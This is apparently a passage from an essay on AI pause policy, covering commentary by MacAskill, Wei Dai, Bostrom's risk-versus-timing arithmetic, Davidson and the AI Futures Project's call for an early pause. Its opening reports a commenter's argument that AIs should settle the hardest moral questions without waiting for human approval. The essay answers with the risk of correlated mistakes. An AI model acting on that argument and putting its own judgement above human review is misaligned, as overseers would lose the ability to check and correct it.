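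Another commenter on MacAskill's essay asked whether he would accept a bolder reply, that AIs should answer the hardest moral questions without waiting for human philosophers to approve the results. If AIs reason at least as well as the best philosophers about familiar problems, we may have no reason to expect them to do worse than humans on unfamiliar ones. The people who would otherwise decide are also far from the best philosophers. The commenter suggested that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, already reasoned better about philosophy and started from better values than the American president, Elon Musk or the general public.

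The comparison with real leaders is fair, but human philosophers make different mistakes and can correct one another, whereas millions of copies of one model might all make the same mistake. The proposal would be safer if several independently trained models reached the same conclusion, though models trained on much the same human writing are only partly independent.

### Would leaders take the advice?

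When MacAskill suggested that leaders should hear AI's conclusions, Wei Dai asked what would happen if leaders couldn't trust those conclusions, or shouldn't. Good advice doesn't help a leader who ignores it, and following bad advice may be worse than having none. Different AIs may also tell different people different things. Dai wondered what Grok, the model made by Musk's company, was telling Musk about philosophy.

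The same commenter asked Wei Dai what he would do with a billion dollars' worth of AI labour if nobody paused. Wei Dai had come to think that humans are terrible at strategy as well as philosophy, so he would prioritise getting good strategic advice. He meant strategy at the highest level, since companies will train AI to plan ordinary tasks anyway. One could begin by asking the AI which questions to ask. A competent strategic AI might also work out how to get leaders and the public to recognise good advice, though they would first need some reason to trust its answer.

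Leaders' reactions to warnings from humans give some idea of how they might react to warnings from an AI. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, reports that when Amodei called in September for companies to pace frontier development, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave cautious support, but the Trump White House pushed back. If a president can dismiss the head of a leading AI company on this subject, he can dismiss that company's model. A pause gives people time to check the model's advice, but only after someone has accepted its advice to pause.

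### Bostrom's model of when to stop

Nick Bostrom also favours reaching AGI before pausing, but his reason is that people might die while waiting for it. His paper sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Import AI, 2026, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark).

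Some invented figures show why he can accept such high risks. Suppose a person would live another 40 years without superintelligence and another 1,000 if it went well, but would die at once if it went badly. Building it would raise that person's life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 96%. Bostrom also considers versions in which each extra year counts for less than the one before. If 1,000 years were worth only five times as much as 40, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 80%, which most people would still find shocking.

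The decision about timing is less extreme. Suppose building superintelligence today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a person has a 1% chance of dying in the coming year. Waiting a year is better for that person if safety research lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points in that time, ignoring the value of the year itself. For an older person with a 6% chance of dying, the risk would have to fall by more than 5 points. This helps explain why Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best timeline, if people close to death count among them.

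The younger person's threshold of 0.8 points a year is low, so steady progress on safety could justify a pause of many years even if future generations counted for nothing. Bostrom's much shorter pauses depend on rapid early gains in safety. Reed (2026) summarised an interview with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, who saw no compelling evidence that companies' alignment plans would still work once AI went from human-level to superhuman. If understanding that step takes years of work, a pause of a few weeks or months is too short.

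One critic objected that Bostrom's paper offers a false choice between building superintelligence and remaining as ignorant and badly coordinated as we are. The critic argued that people could use more limited AI to improve medicine and their own judgement, and that each gain in wisdom would make later gambles less reckless. Longer lives alone would weaken Bostrom's conclusion only slightly. If limited AI extended the person's remaining life from 40 years to 80, the acceptable risk would fall only from 96% to 92%. The criticism is stronger against his conclusions about timing, because better medicine would reduce the number of people who die during a pause, and better judgement would make the pause more productive.

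Bostrom shares Davidson's fear of stopping too early, and lists other ways a pause could go wrong. Companies might spend their effort on paperwork, development might move underground or to the military, and countries might cheat. A reader replied that a pause in 2023 might have come too early, but that a pause in 2026 was unlikely to.

### Has the moment for a later pause come?

By late 2026, AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and it was doing a growing share of the leading AI companies' research. It had apparently produced nothing comparable on consciousness or on how to tell good philosophy from bad. Dickens noted in July that recent models had improved more at mathematics and coding than at writing or philosophy.

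Supporters of waiting wanted to stop once AI could help with the hardest problems but before it set off an intelligence explosion. If AI becomes good at philosophy much later than at AI research, there may be no such point. People would then have to stop without all the help they hoped for, or continue and risk being unable to stop.

The time left for preparation is also short. Two years from Davidson's comment is April 2028. Irving thought in June 2026 that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, so as early as mid-2028. If verification technology takes one or two years to prepare, governments that want it by April 2028 have to begin by April 2027 at the latest, and they also have to negotiate the agreement it would verify.

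Davidson already accepted some of this. He said the world was very far from a pause but might well need one within two years, and he definitely supported efforts to bring one closer. He agreed that arguing about the exact date could do harm if it made any pause less likely, and he preferred a world about to begin an international pause to the actual one. The reader of *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* who worried about concentrating power also wanted people to prepare for a pause. Neither view is a reason to delay building the means to stop.

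The AI Futures Project's Plan A puts its pause in the mid-2030s, but Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown such as Plan A. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without letting China win.

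Lifland and his colleagues also reject the hope that companies can use AI to finish the safety work quickly. Even with that help, they don't think anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. They expect many years of slowdown to be necessary. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so they think an international agreement will probably be necessary too. They were responding to Amodei, who believes companies can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

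Their sequence closely resembles Wei Dai's two pauses. The first pause would give governments time to reach an agreement, and the second would come when AI experts could do much of the remaining work. The sequence also means that no one has to decide now whether AI will ever be good at philosophy, because people could study that during the slowdown. Dickens suspects that the choice of dates may disappear, because by the time campaigners have won enough political support and governments have written the rules, "as soon as possible" may mean "at human level".
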